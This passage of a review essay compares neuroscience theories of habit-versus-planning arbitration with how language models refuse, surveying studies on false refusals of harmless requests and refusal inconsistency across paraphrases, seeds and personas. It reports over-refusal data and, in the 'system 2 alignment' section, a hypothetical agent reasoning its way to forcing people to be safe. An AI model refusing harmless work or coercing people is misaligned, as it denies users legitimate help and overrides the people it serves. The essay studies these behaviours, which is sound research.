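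When two rewards are equally good, their stored values keep overlapping and information is still worth waiting for. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain why rats that could press either of two levers for two equally attractive foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. If one food were much better, their theory predicts that the choice would become habitual. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, the difference between the rewards doesn't play this role, so an experiment could distinguish the two theories. A related model by Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, which Ding also describes, divides the uncertainty of an action's value by the difference between the two options' values and starts simulating outcomes when the result passes a fixed threshold.

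Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their rule. The rule assumes that deliberation always reveals the true values, and it estimates the benefit of deliberating only from stored ones. If an experimenter tells people that a reward has changed, their stored values stay the same, so the rule doesn't trigger deliberation. Yet in the diamonds-and-gold experiment, people who had trained for three days sharply reduced their pressing for gold after reading a message. Either they had never stopped deliberating or something outside the rule prompted them to deliberate.

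### Weighing reward against effort

Kool, Cushman and Gershman treat planning as work that people prefer to avoid unless it pays. In their account the brain learns how much reward each controller tends to earn in the present task and charges the model-based controller for its effort. One way to write the condition for planning is

stakes × (points earned by planning − points earned with stored values) > cost of effort

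In another invented example, planning earns an extra 0.2 points per trial, but at normal stakes the effort is as bad as losing 0.5 points, so planning isn't worthwhile. If every point is worth five times as much, the gain is equivalent to 1 point at normal stakes, which outweighs the effort. The theories based on uncertainty and reliability do not predict this change, because a bigger prize makes neither controller more accurate.

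The original two-step task was poorly suited to testing the idea. Kool and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners and found that those who planned more earned no more, partly because the chances of reward were hard to estimate from single wins and losses. They designed a new version in which a given first choice always led to the same second screen and rewards were numbers of points. Each trial began on one of two starting screens, which led to the same second screens. A planner can apply what it learned from one starting screen to the other, while a model-free learner has to learn each separately. People who planned more earned more in this version (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.10 in the original task).

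In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, the same team told participants at the start of each trial whether its points would count once or five times, and fitted a separate arbitration weight for each kind of trial. In the new task, the median weight was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. The analysis also let learning rates and randomness vary with the stakes, so changes in those can't easily explain the difference. In the original task, where planning earned nothing extra, higher stakes had no significant effect on the weight, but people did choose the better-looking option more consistently, so they had evidently noticed the stakes.

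The second result matters more than the first because it counts against a simple rule of "plan harder when more is at stake". It is not clear-cut, since the median weight in the original task also rose, from 0.17 to 0.31, and individual estimates varied greatly. But the effect was reliably larger in the new task when the two tasks were compared directly (p = 0.014).

Keramati and colleagues' rule might accommodate the first experiment. If high stakes multiply the stored values by five on a single trial, they also multiply the value of information but barely change the average reward rate. But because the rule assumes that deliberation always reveals the truth, it would probably predict more planning in the original task too.

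Any theory of this kind also faces a regress, because deciding whether to deliberate takes deliberation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain learns the value of each controller from past reward, as it might learn the value of pressing a lever, which would make the arbiter model-free. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, draws a related distinction between using value to compare options and using it to choose among the systems that compare them.

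### Evidence from brains

If the brain tracks how reliable each controller is, activity in some region should reflect it. Kim and colleagues scanned 22 of their participants and found such a signal in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the lower side of the front of the brain. Activity there followed the reliability of both controllers, and most closely that of whichever was more reliable at the time. This repeated the 2014 finding. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (Heo, Sung and Lee, 2021) found the signal again in 28 people, both in this region and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. A signal for the higher of the two reliabilities doesn't identify which controller it belongs to, so a brain would need more than this signal to set the weight.

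The region may also have a more general role. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports overlapping activity when people weighed what they learned from others against what they learned on their own.

Brain scans can't show whether the region changes behaviour. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested this by applying weak electric currents over part of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that earlier work had linked to reliability. Exciting and inhibiting the area shifted control in opposite directions. This is the most direct evidence for an arbiter in people, although a current that helped or hindered planning itself might have similar effects.

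In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tried to disrupt the planner. Twenty-five people played the two-step task on three days, each time after magnetic pulses to a different place: the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the left one, or the top of the head as a control. Disrupting the right side reduced model-based control compared with pulses to the top of the head, and model-free control did not change significantly. But the effects of disrupting the right and left sides did not differ significantly, so the study provides little evidence on whether the effect is specific to the right. After disruption of the left side, people with a larger working memory kept more of their model-based control. If the pulses made planning less certain, an intact arbiter would also have given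 it less weight. The result is therefore better evidence that a separate planner exists than evidence of where the arbiter is.

Damage to the infralimbic cortex makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Daw, Niv and Dayan mention this region as a possible arbiter between the controllers because researchers do not usually count it as part of the habit system.

Recordings from single neurons show in more detail which signals the arbiter could use. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) recorded from 661 neurons in two monkeys that had learned a two-step task. Model-based values appeared mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, and in the caudate, part of the striatum. In the caudate, the values of the two options swapped when the monkey reached the unusual screen,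 as expected if the brain uses knowledge of the task. Neurons in the striatum also responded positively to the present reward and negatively to the previous one, which resembles a model-free prediction error.

Miranda and colleagues did not identify a neuron or region that sets the weight. The anterior cingulate carried model-free values as well, and the caudate showed signs of both kinds of learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues had found a similar mixture in the human striatum. The strict separation in the early theories therefore looks more like a modelling convenience than a description of the brain.

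Lesion work in monkeys also shows that a change in one controller can easily be mistaken for a change in the arbiter. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) examines two strategies other than model-based and model-free control: learning which object is rewarding and learning which action is. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on the action-based strategy and responded faster. A change in one parameter of the study's model could explain this bias without assuming any damage to arbitration.

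### A division that comes from a cost on complexity

The theories above start with two known controllers and add a rule for choosing between them. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2022) ask why the two kinds of control exist. They answer that simple behaviour takes less information to describe, and that a learner may benefit from keeping its behaviour simple.

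They trained an agent made of two neural networks. One, the control policy, chooses the actions. The other, the default policy, learns to predict those choices. In outline, training maximizes

reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + distance between the control policy and the default)

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. The penalty on complexity leaves the default with only the regularities that hold in most situations. The control policy can respond to details of the present case, but every departure from the default costs something. In the two-step task, the default came to behave in a model-free way and the control policy in a model-based way, even though the designers had not assigned either role.

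The agent needs no separate arbiter. It departs from its default when the extra reward outweighs the penalty, so larger rewards should produce more departures, in line with Kool and colleagues' account. The designers built in two networks and penalized only one, but the kind of control each network took on emerged without being built in. The simulation shows that pressure for simplicity is enough to produce this division, but not that it produced the division in brains.

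### What should shift control

The theories name many of the same influences but do not always agree on their direction:

| Variable | Expected effect | Where the theories differ |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Towards stored values | Uncertainty theory: not if the task is complex or the reward is one step away. Delay theory: not if the options stay equally good. |
| More uncertainty | Away from the controller whose predictions suffer | Uncertainty theory: unexpected changes in the task favour planning. Reliability theory: unpredictable transitions favour stored values. |
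| More complexity | Towards planning, up to a point | Uncertainty theory: experience spreads thinner, which hurts stored values, but longer searches add error. Effort theory: harder planning has to earn more. |
| Higher stakes | Towards planning, if planning earns more | Uncertainty and reliability theories: no effect. |
| Less time | Towards stored values | Delay theory: the cost of time depends on how fast rewards normally arrive. The uncertainty and reliability formulas contain no term for time. |

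Time is a special case because a deadline can change behaviour without any arbitration. Hurried people in the forced-response test may have pressed the old key because that response was ready first, without judging whether planning was worth the effort.

Training simultaneously makes stored values more certain, reduces reward prediction errors and lowers the value of further information, so an experiment that only adds training will rarely distinguish between the theories. Changing the stakes from one trial to the next is more informative, because it leaves what the person has learned unchanged and only some of the theories predict an effect.

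## What the two controllers could be in a language model

The arbitration theories assume two controllers to choose between. This is reasonable for rats, since damage to one brain region can impair one kind of control and leave the other working. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, so the comparison has to start with a guess about what the two controllers would be. Three plausible guesses lead to different predictions about the Python question.

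### Three candidate mappings

The most obvious mapping is the chain-of-thought mapping, which treats an immediate answer as stored and an answer reached through written reasoning as recomputed. It fits what researchers know about ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply, and in which removing a single direction from the activations disabled refusal entirely. Such a simple mechanism seems unlikely to involve much weighing of consequences. If this mapping is right, a model that has to answer immediately should treat "kill" and "stop" differently and overlook the patient on the ventilator, but the same model should treat the two wordings alike and notice the patient once it can write out its reasoning.

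The single-pass mapping puts both controllers inside one pass through the network. The weights hold trained dispositions, and the same pass also uses facts in the prompt, so the ventilator could change even the first token of the reply. Written reasoning might still improve the answer, but it would not mark the boundary between the two controllers. The mapping also predicts that an experimenter could intervene inside the network to weaken the model's response to wording while leaving its response to facts intact, and vice versa. If every intervention weakened both, there would be little reason to speak of two controllers.

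The reasoning-length mapping is mainly about the arbiter. Developers can give a model a setting for how much to reason, and training can also teach it to reason at length about some prompts and briefly about others. Software outside the model can do the same job, for example by asking for slower reasoning when the model's output probabilities are spread out. In each case, something other than the answer sets the balance between stored and recomputed values. A familiar-looking prompt should then get brief reasoning and a stored response, even if one unfamiliar fact makes the case unusual. A routine coding question that mentions a ventilator halfway through would be a good test. This mapping depends on the chain-of-thought mapping, because reasoning length matters only if reasoning recomputes something.

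| Mapping | Stored evaluation | Recomputed evaluation | What sets the balance | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Whether the model reasons first | Immediate answers follow new facts just as well |
| Single pass | Dispositions in the weights | Use of facts in the prompt | Activations during the pass | No intervention separates the effect of wording from the effect of facts |
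| Reasoning length | Answer after little reasoning | Answer after more reasoning | A setting or a trained habit | More reasoning makes answers no more sensitive to facts |

### The hypothesis as a mixture

All three mappings fit the same formula:

P(refuse) = (1 − w) × stored tendency + w × recomputed tendency

Each tendency is the probability that the model would refuse if that controller alone decided. The arbitration weight w can differ from prompt to prompt. The numbers below are invented:

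| Request | Stored tendency | Recomputed tendency | P(refuse) if w = 0.3 | P(refuse) if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill" the program | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| "Stop" the program | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "Stop" the program that runs a ventilator | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

When w is 0.3, changing the word moves the refusal rate by 49 percentage points, and adding the ventilator moves it by 26. When w is 0.9, changing the word moves it by 7 points, and adding the ventilator moves it by 79.

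Researchers can't infer w from a single refusal rate, because many combinations of tendencies and weights would produce it, but comparing two prompts is more useful. If the prompts differ only in a relevant fact, the refusal rate should change by w times the change in the recomputed tendency. If they differ only in wording, it should change by (1 − w) times the change in the stored tendency. Both rules assume that w is the same for the two prompts, which may be false. For example, the word "kill" could itself make the model reason more carefully. If w could take any value for any prompt, the formula would fit every possible result, so to make it testable, researchers have to specify in advance what raises or lowers w. Candidates from theories of arbitration in the brain include uncertainty and the stakes.

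The formula also differs slightly from the one for people. In the standard model of the two-step task, described in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), w mixes the values of the actions, and a separate rule turns the result into a choice. The formula above mixes probabilities, as if one controller or the other produced each reply. The difference matters when one tendency is very strong. Suppose the probability of refusing is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)), where the score measures the tendency to refuse. A stored score of 6 gives a 99.8% chance of refusing, and a recomputed score of −2 gives 12%. With w at 0.5, mixing the probabilities gives a 56% chance, but mixing the scores gives a score of 2, or an 88% chance. If language models mix scores, a heavily trained refusal could outweigh a sound judgment even when both have equal weight.

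### Where the analogy breaks

A rat's stored values change slowly as it acts, and devaluation tests rely on this. A deployed model's weights do not learn from reward during a conversation, so a stored refusal doesn't change, however often it turns out to be pointless. A user who objects to the refusal may get a better answer, but only because the objection is part of the prompt.

Memory also works differently in language models than in people. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* points out that a model's context may still contain what a person would have to memorize. People plan less when they have to remember numbers during the two-step task, but a model that can reread every earlier trial may not show the same effect.

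The two supposed controllers also share one set of weights, so retraining a model to stop refusing harmless requests may change how it reasons about dangerous ones. The human theory contains a milder form of this sharing. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* calculates the model-based value of a first choice partly from model-free values of the second. Two kinds of control can therefore share parts, but an experimenter can't identify the two kinds in a language model just by looking at how engineers built it.

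The most serious problem for the chain-of-thought mapping is that written reasoning can itself be a trained routine. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask why a learner rewarded only for results would learn to think. They define thinking as actions that bring no reward and don't change the outside world but lead the learner to act better afterwards. Their example is an agent in a row of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two "thought states", one in which it always walks left and one in which it always walks right. It starts in the state that walks left, and switching states takes one step.

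Each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by 0.9. If the reward is 1 and the goal is six moves away, walking straight there is worth 0.59, and switching states first is worth 0.53. At the start, the agent would get nothing by acting immediately, because its habit leads the wrong way. After one round of learning, it therefore switches states before it walks. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the goal, and after ten, it walks right from every position without switching first.

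Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal learner in their framework never thinks, because every thought delays the reward. Practice similarly turns deliberate actions into habits in people and rats. A language model keeps receiving prompts it has not seen before, so it may never reach the point where thinking stops helping.

The agent in this example never predicts the consequences of its actions. Thinking helps only by giving it access to a better response that it already had. A language model's reasoning could work the same way. Once the model has written that a request may violate a safety policy, a refusal becomes the likely continuation, even if the text never examines the consequences. A judgment reached this way is stored, even if the reasoning is long.

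### What model-free training can produce

Model-free training can produce more than model-free control, so researchers can't classify a model's judgments by how developers trained it. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed this by using a model-free method to train a small recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one step to the next. The network played many short games based on the two-step task. One first choice led to the first of two screens 75% of the time and to the second 25% of the time, and the other choice had the opposite odds. One screen gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and which screen gave more rewards was random in each game. At every step, the network's input included its previous action and the reward it had just received.

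The team then froze the weights and tested the network on new games. The network still learned within each game, because its activations recorded what had happened. After a reward on an unusual screen, it tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would. By the usual analysis, its behaviour was perfectly model-based. When the team removed rewards from the input, the network performed no better than chance.

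In another of the team's experiments, a network with frozen weights chose between two options whose chances of reward changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. It learned faster in the games where the chances changed quickly. A network with frozen weights can therefore still learn from rewards that appear in its input. Deployed language models can also learn from results within a single conversation, which makes the contrast between them and rats less sharp.

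Wang and colleagues doubted that their network was planning. The odds of reaching each screen were the same in every game, so it could have learned four fixed responses, one for each combination of screen and reward. For example, if the right-hand screen gave a reward, the network would next pick the option that usually leads there. These responses produce exactly the model-based pattern without any prediction at the moment of choice. Reversing the odds after training would separate the two explanations, because a network that relied on fixed responses would keep choosing as if the old odds held, whereas a planner could adjust.

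More varied training may bring a network closer to real planning. Wang and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate a standard planning method. They expected networks trained on varied but related tasks to fall in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based control. Stronger evidence came later, in a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues that Hanna and Corrado describe. Bush and colleagues examined the inside of a network trained by model-free methods and found that it proposed and evaluated possible sequences of actions.

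Rewarding a language model for whole answers does not by itself produce stored evaluations. If the training covers only a few kinds of request, each with one correct response, the model can do well by learning those responses. Learning to use the rules and facts helps more when they vary across thousands of cases. The variety of the training may therefore matter more than whether the training method was model-free.

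### Language models play the two-step task

Researchers have since given the two-step task to language models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses a language model called Centaur, argues that any system needs at least three abilities to do the task: learning gradually from feedback, using knowledge of where each choice leads, and remembering the first decision until the outcome arrives. A language model with fixed weights has to learn from the record of earlier trials in its prompt.

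In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) had GPT-3 play 200 games of 20 trials each. In each trial, GPT-3 chose a spaceship to planet X or Y, reached the chosen planet 70% of the time, and traded with aliens for treasure or junk. When it landed on the other planet, it became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure and more likely to repeat it after finding junk, which matches model-based control. Yet GPT-3 also gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. For example, when asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, it answered 100 minutes instead of 5.

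The same model therefore looked deliberate on one test and reflexive on another, without a change of setting. Binz and Schulz concluded that whether it deliberates might be a more nuanced question than they had first thought. But the two-step result also has a simpler explanation. Each choice was named after the planet it usually led to. A model could produce both results without using the odds, by picking the planet where treasure last appeared and avoiding the one where junk last appeared. The task was also already well known, so GPT-3's training text may have described it. That problem is common. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

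*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments. Larger models behaved in a more model-based way on the two-step task, and GPT-4 did so more than people. The amount of training data made no clear difference. The team then asked five of the models to reason before choosing. Telling them to work through the problem in small steps raised the model-based score by about 65% on average, while telling them to begin by identifying the relevant concepts and principles raised it by about 119%.

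These gains support the chain-of-thought mapping only as a matter of degree, because the models already showed some model-based behaviour without the extra instructions. The ranking of the two prompts also reversed on a task about updating probabilities, where working in small steps improved accuracy by 9% and starting from principles improved it by 3%. An arbiter that controlled only the amount of reasoning would not capture this difference, because what the model reasons about also matters.

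GPT-3 and the CogBench models were early systems, and neither study looked inside them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked inside Llama 3 70B, using a simpler game in which a given choice always led to the same place. The model played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. It often found the best strategy, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, the researchers found a feature that had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of a model-free learner. When they switched it off, the model played worse and its choices looked less like those of a model-free learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not have this effect on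 its choices.

A model-free learner explained Llama's choices better than a learner based only on immediate reward or one that repeated its past actions. The team did not test a model-based learner, and the game had no rare transitions, so it could not provide the usual evidence of planning. The results therefore don't contradict the finding of model-based behaviour in GPT-3. In another experiment, without rewards, Llama was given the route of a random walk through 15 linked places. Some of its features resembled the successor representation, the strategy that would let a rat pass a devaluation test without planning, so Llama may not fit either category.

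The distinction between model-free and model-based learning also doesn't match the distinction between stored and recomputed evaluations. Llama calculated the values in this game from rewards listed in its prompt, and different rewards would have given different values. By the definitions used here, Llama's values are recomputed, even if it used a model-free method. Two-step experiments show that a network can calculate values within a single pass, as the single-pass mapping requires. They provide little evidence about refusals that training has already fixed in the weights.

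### Refusal as control

NeuroCogMap studied refusals directly. It grouped the internal features of several models into "parcels" according to what activated them, labelled each parcel with a function, and compared parcel activity in successful and failed refusals of harmful requests. Parcels with labels such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" were more active during successful refusals, while activity shifted towards parcels for concrete actions and procedures during failures. The paper describes refusal failure as a shift from control to procedural execution, and argues that the model still recognizes the harm but does not act on that recognition.

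This result doesn't show a habit overpowering deliberation, because the researchers measured activations while the network processed the answer. Refusals are about law and ethics, while harmful answers list steps, so different parcels would be active even if the same process had produced both. That difference in content also makes it less surprising that a detector built from the parcels separated failures from refusals almost perfectly (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing). Measuring activations at the end of the prompt, before any answer exists, would be more informative.

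The team's intervention is better evidence. Adjusting the parcels in Gemma2-2B raised correct refusals on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, so the parcels affect behaviour. But "control" in this study means holding back a harmful answer, and either a stored or a recomputed refusal can do that. The false refusal of the Python question might involve the same parcels. To connect the parcels with recomputed evaluation, an experimenter would have to show that they respond when a new fact makes a request harmful or harmless. Gemma2-2B is also a base model, without the post-training that teaches an assistant to refuse, so the result may not apply to deployed assistants' refusals.

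### Can reasoning turn trained responses into goals?

Two researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience, Beren Millidge and Seth Herd, have argued that reasoning can do more than improve an answer. In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A direct optimizer assesses the outcomes of particular actions and picks the best. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions, so it does most of the computation before the situation arises. A trained refusal looks like amortized optimization, while a judgment reached by working through the consequences looks more like direct optimization.

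Millidge thinks people combine the two. Past reward leaves them with learned behaviours that need not be consistent. When rewards give little guidance, people ask what they *should* do and plan with concepts learned from their culture. On this account, deliberation is a series of steps, each relying on learned associations. A language model could deliberate in a similar way by writing a question, reading it back and continuing. Its conclusion could be new even though the concepts it used, such as harm, came from training.

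In *system 2 alignment*, Herd applies a related idea to language models that carry out long tasks. Herd expects these agents to have "habits" of thought and action from training, along with explicit goals from their developers and users, and is concerned about what happens when they reason about those goals. Suppose an agent is comparing products and divides the job into smaller tasks. After finishing each one, it checks what the task was for, which leads it back to the user's request. If it then asks why it should follow the request, it finds no higher written goal, only its tendencies from training. To answer, it may have to work out what those tendencies amount to, and may consider situations far outside its training.

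A trained tendency to avoid harm could then become an explicit goal, which the model could apply in unexpected ways. In an extreme case, its reasoning might lead to the conclusion that preventing harm requires forcing people to be safe. Herd doesn't claim this is likely, and accepts that a well-behaved model may settle on good goals. The same process can be useful, as in the Python question, where a model inclined to refuse might work out what the refusal is meant to prevent, find that nobody would be hurt, and give the command.

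Both arguments concern what reasoning could do, and neither establishes how often it happens. Reasoning may also be unnecessary, because a model-free system can pursue a goal if its input includes the goal, its training contained actions that served similar goals, and it generalizes well. For example, a model trained on many pairs of company rules and requests might immediately produce the right answer under a new rule, and change that answer when the rule changes, without writing any reasoning or predicting any consequences. It would pass a simple devaluation test because its behaviour would follow the current goal.

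The objection weakens the chain-of-thought mapping more than the single-pass mapping, which already allows an immediate answer to follow new rules and facts. It also makes it harder to test whether an evaluation is stored or recomputed, because a system that has learned which actions suit a wide range of goals will behave, near its training examples, like one that works out consequences. The two systems should behave differently on unfamiliar combinations, such as two ordinary rules that together make a harmless-looking request dangerous. The system that works out consequences can detect the danger in a new combination, while the other will detect it only if its training generalizes that far.

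## Why near-identical prompts get different answers

A model may refuse one prompt and answer a close paraphrase because it switched between controllers, but chance, a grading error, a subtle change in the question or a request close to the model's limit could each produce the same result. Inconsistent refusals are evidence of arbitration between controllers only if these simpler causes can't explain them.

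### Contradictory refusals across paraphrases

A refusal rate can't reveal contradictions, because it counts each prompt separately. Anonto and colleagues therefore compared each refused prompt with similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They started with 2,000 prompts from tests of false refusal and generated five rewordings of each. An automatic filter kept a rewording if its meaning stayed fairly close to the original, its wording differed enough, and its risk score fell in a middle range.

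For every refused prompt, the team found the five most similar accepted prompts and scored each pair:

confusion score = 0.4 × difference in token meanings + 0.1 × difference in token probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. Confusion depth measures how much the index varies among them.

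| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused prompts at nearly the same rate, with 499 and 500 refusals respectively, but 204 of Mistral's refusals reached the confusion threshold, compared with 2 of Qwen's.

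This doesn't mean that Mistral contradicted itself a hundred times as often. Half of the score comes from perplexity, which depends on the model, so two models that refused the same prompts could have different confusion rates. The accepted prompts also come from the whole collection, so they may belong to a different cluster from the refused ones. Counting the clusters that contain both refused and accepted prompts would measure contradictions more directly.

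Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals were more coherent for risky-sounding prompts, with a confusion rate of 28%, compared with about 60% for safer ones. But the rate was just as low (27%) for low-risk prompts that shared few characters with the original, so overlap in wording may matter more than risk. Both interpretations are tentative because each group contained only 11 to 32 refusals.

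### Chance, hardware and the grader

Some inconsistency remains even when the prompt stays the same. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models the same 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed fixes the random numbers used for sampling.) Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if the label on its replies changed at least once.

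| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Across all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model.

Answers flip even at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. Larsen suspects rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%.

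The judge caused some of the flips too. Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply all five times to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. So the judge caused at least 9 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The number may be higher, since this check covers only identical replies. The same check found one case in 643 for Llama.

The choice of labels had a larger effect. The average flip rate across all runs falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found a similar problem when six frontier models judged one another's replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement was 0.90 on whether a model had resisted an instruction to leave values out of its reasoning, but only 0.41 on which of three kinds of compliance it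 had shown. Switches between refusing and complying are therefore more reliable than switches between degrees of help.

Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, but the large models of 2026 also give mixed answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts. Jordan then repeated every refused prompt four times, except the clearly harmful ones, and counted a reply only if two judges agreed on it. Of 4,518 refusals, at least 399 (9%) were followed by mixed answers when the prompt was repeated.

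Some refusals may not come from the language model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. Of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code. On a smaller set of prompts, rewriting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. Weidener and colleagues think the difference comes more from how Anthropic serves its models than from the models' weights. A refusal issued by software around the model can be consistent and still carry no information about the model's own evaluation.

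### Paraphrases that change the question

Two prompts can look equivalent to a researcher and still be different requests. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused when asked for a list of local providers. When asked for advice or for someone to trust, they refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. A model that weighs consequences could reasonably name local doctors but refuse to vouch for one.

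*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a careful design that failed in this way. The experimenters wrote five versions of each kind of objection to a model's answer. Models abandoned their answer 0.9% of the time after one version, but appeared to do so 25–30% of the time after three others. Those three did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider. When a user wrote that the model's friends disagreed, for example, the model replied that it had no friends. A second round of grading showed that 50–99% of the apparent retreats, depending on the model, rejected the objection's premise without withdrawing the answer.

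Jordan deliberately changed the meaning of 265 refused requests, replacing a demand for something usable, such as instructions or code, with a request for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared completely in 263 cases, so the models' refusals clearly depended on the kind of output requested. The models might have computed that an explanation is less dangerous, or training might have linked refusal to requests for instructions.

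### Roles and personas

Two prompts can also set the same task and differ only in the person they mention. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on three classification tasks, with 15 personas and nine wordings, at temperature 0. A prompt might ask whether a Muslim person would say that one sentence follows from another. On average, models refused 1.4% of these logic questions, 5.6% of questions about politeness and 14.7% of questions about offensiveness. Across tasks, they refused 14.7% of prompts that mentioned a Black person and 4.2% of prompts that mentioned an able-bodied person.

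The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Wording ranks last on average, but that average includes several models that almost never refused, so paraphrasing could hardly have changed their answers. The personas were groups whose view of an insult the model was asked to predict, rather than characters for it to adopt. Adding a persona therefore changes the question, and the model may be refusing to generalize about the group.

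In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, with and without a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The statement raised refusals by Gemma 4, released in 2026, from 10.7% to 21.8%. Apertus's refusals rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German, and Qwen 3's barely changed. The researchers also tested a reworded statement on one category of prompts. Llama's refusals changed by one in 200, but Apertus's rose from 29 to 55, so the statement's exact wording affected Apertus as well as the role it described.

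### Option order, labels and answer words

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can reorder the options without changing what they mean. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet, the model still chose the later one about half the time. The order of the options largely decided its choice, so it wasn't guessing. The style of the labels and the size of the larger sum had almost no effect.

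Models differ in which features of a prompt affect their answers. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), prompts asked for an arbitrary choice among four meaningless labels. Grok 3 always chose the first in the list, while a version of Cohere's Command model tended to choose a particular label wherever it appeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found few large order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, where they reached 23.3 percentage points.

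Averages hide these effects, just as refusal rates hide contradictory refusals. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) changed the position of the "unknown" option in a test of social bias, and the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, because most of the switches cancelled each other out.

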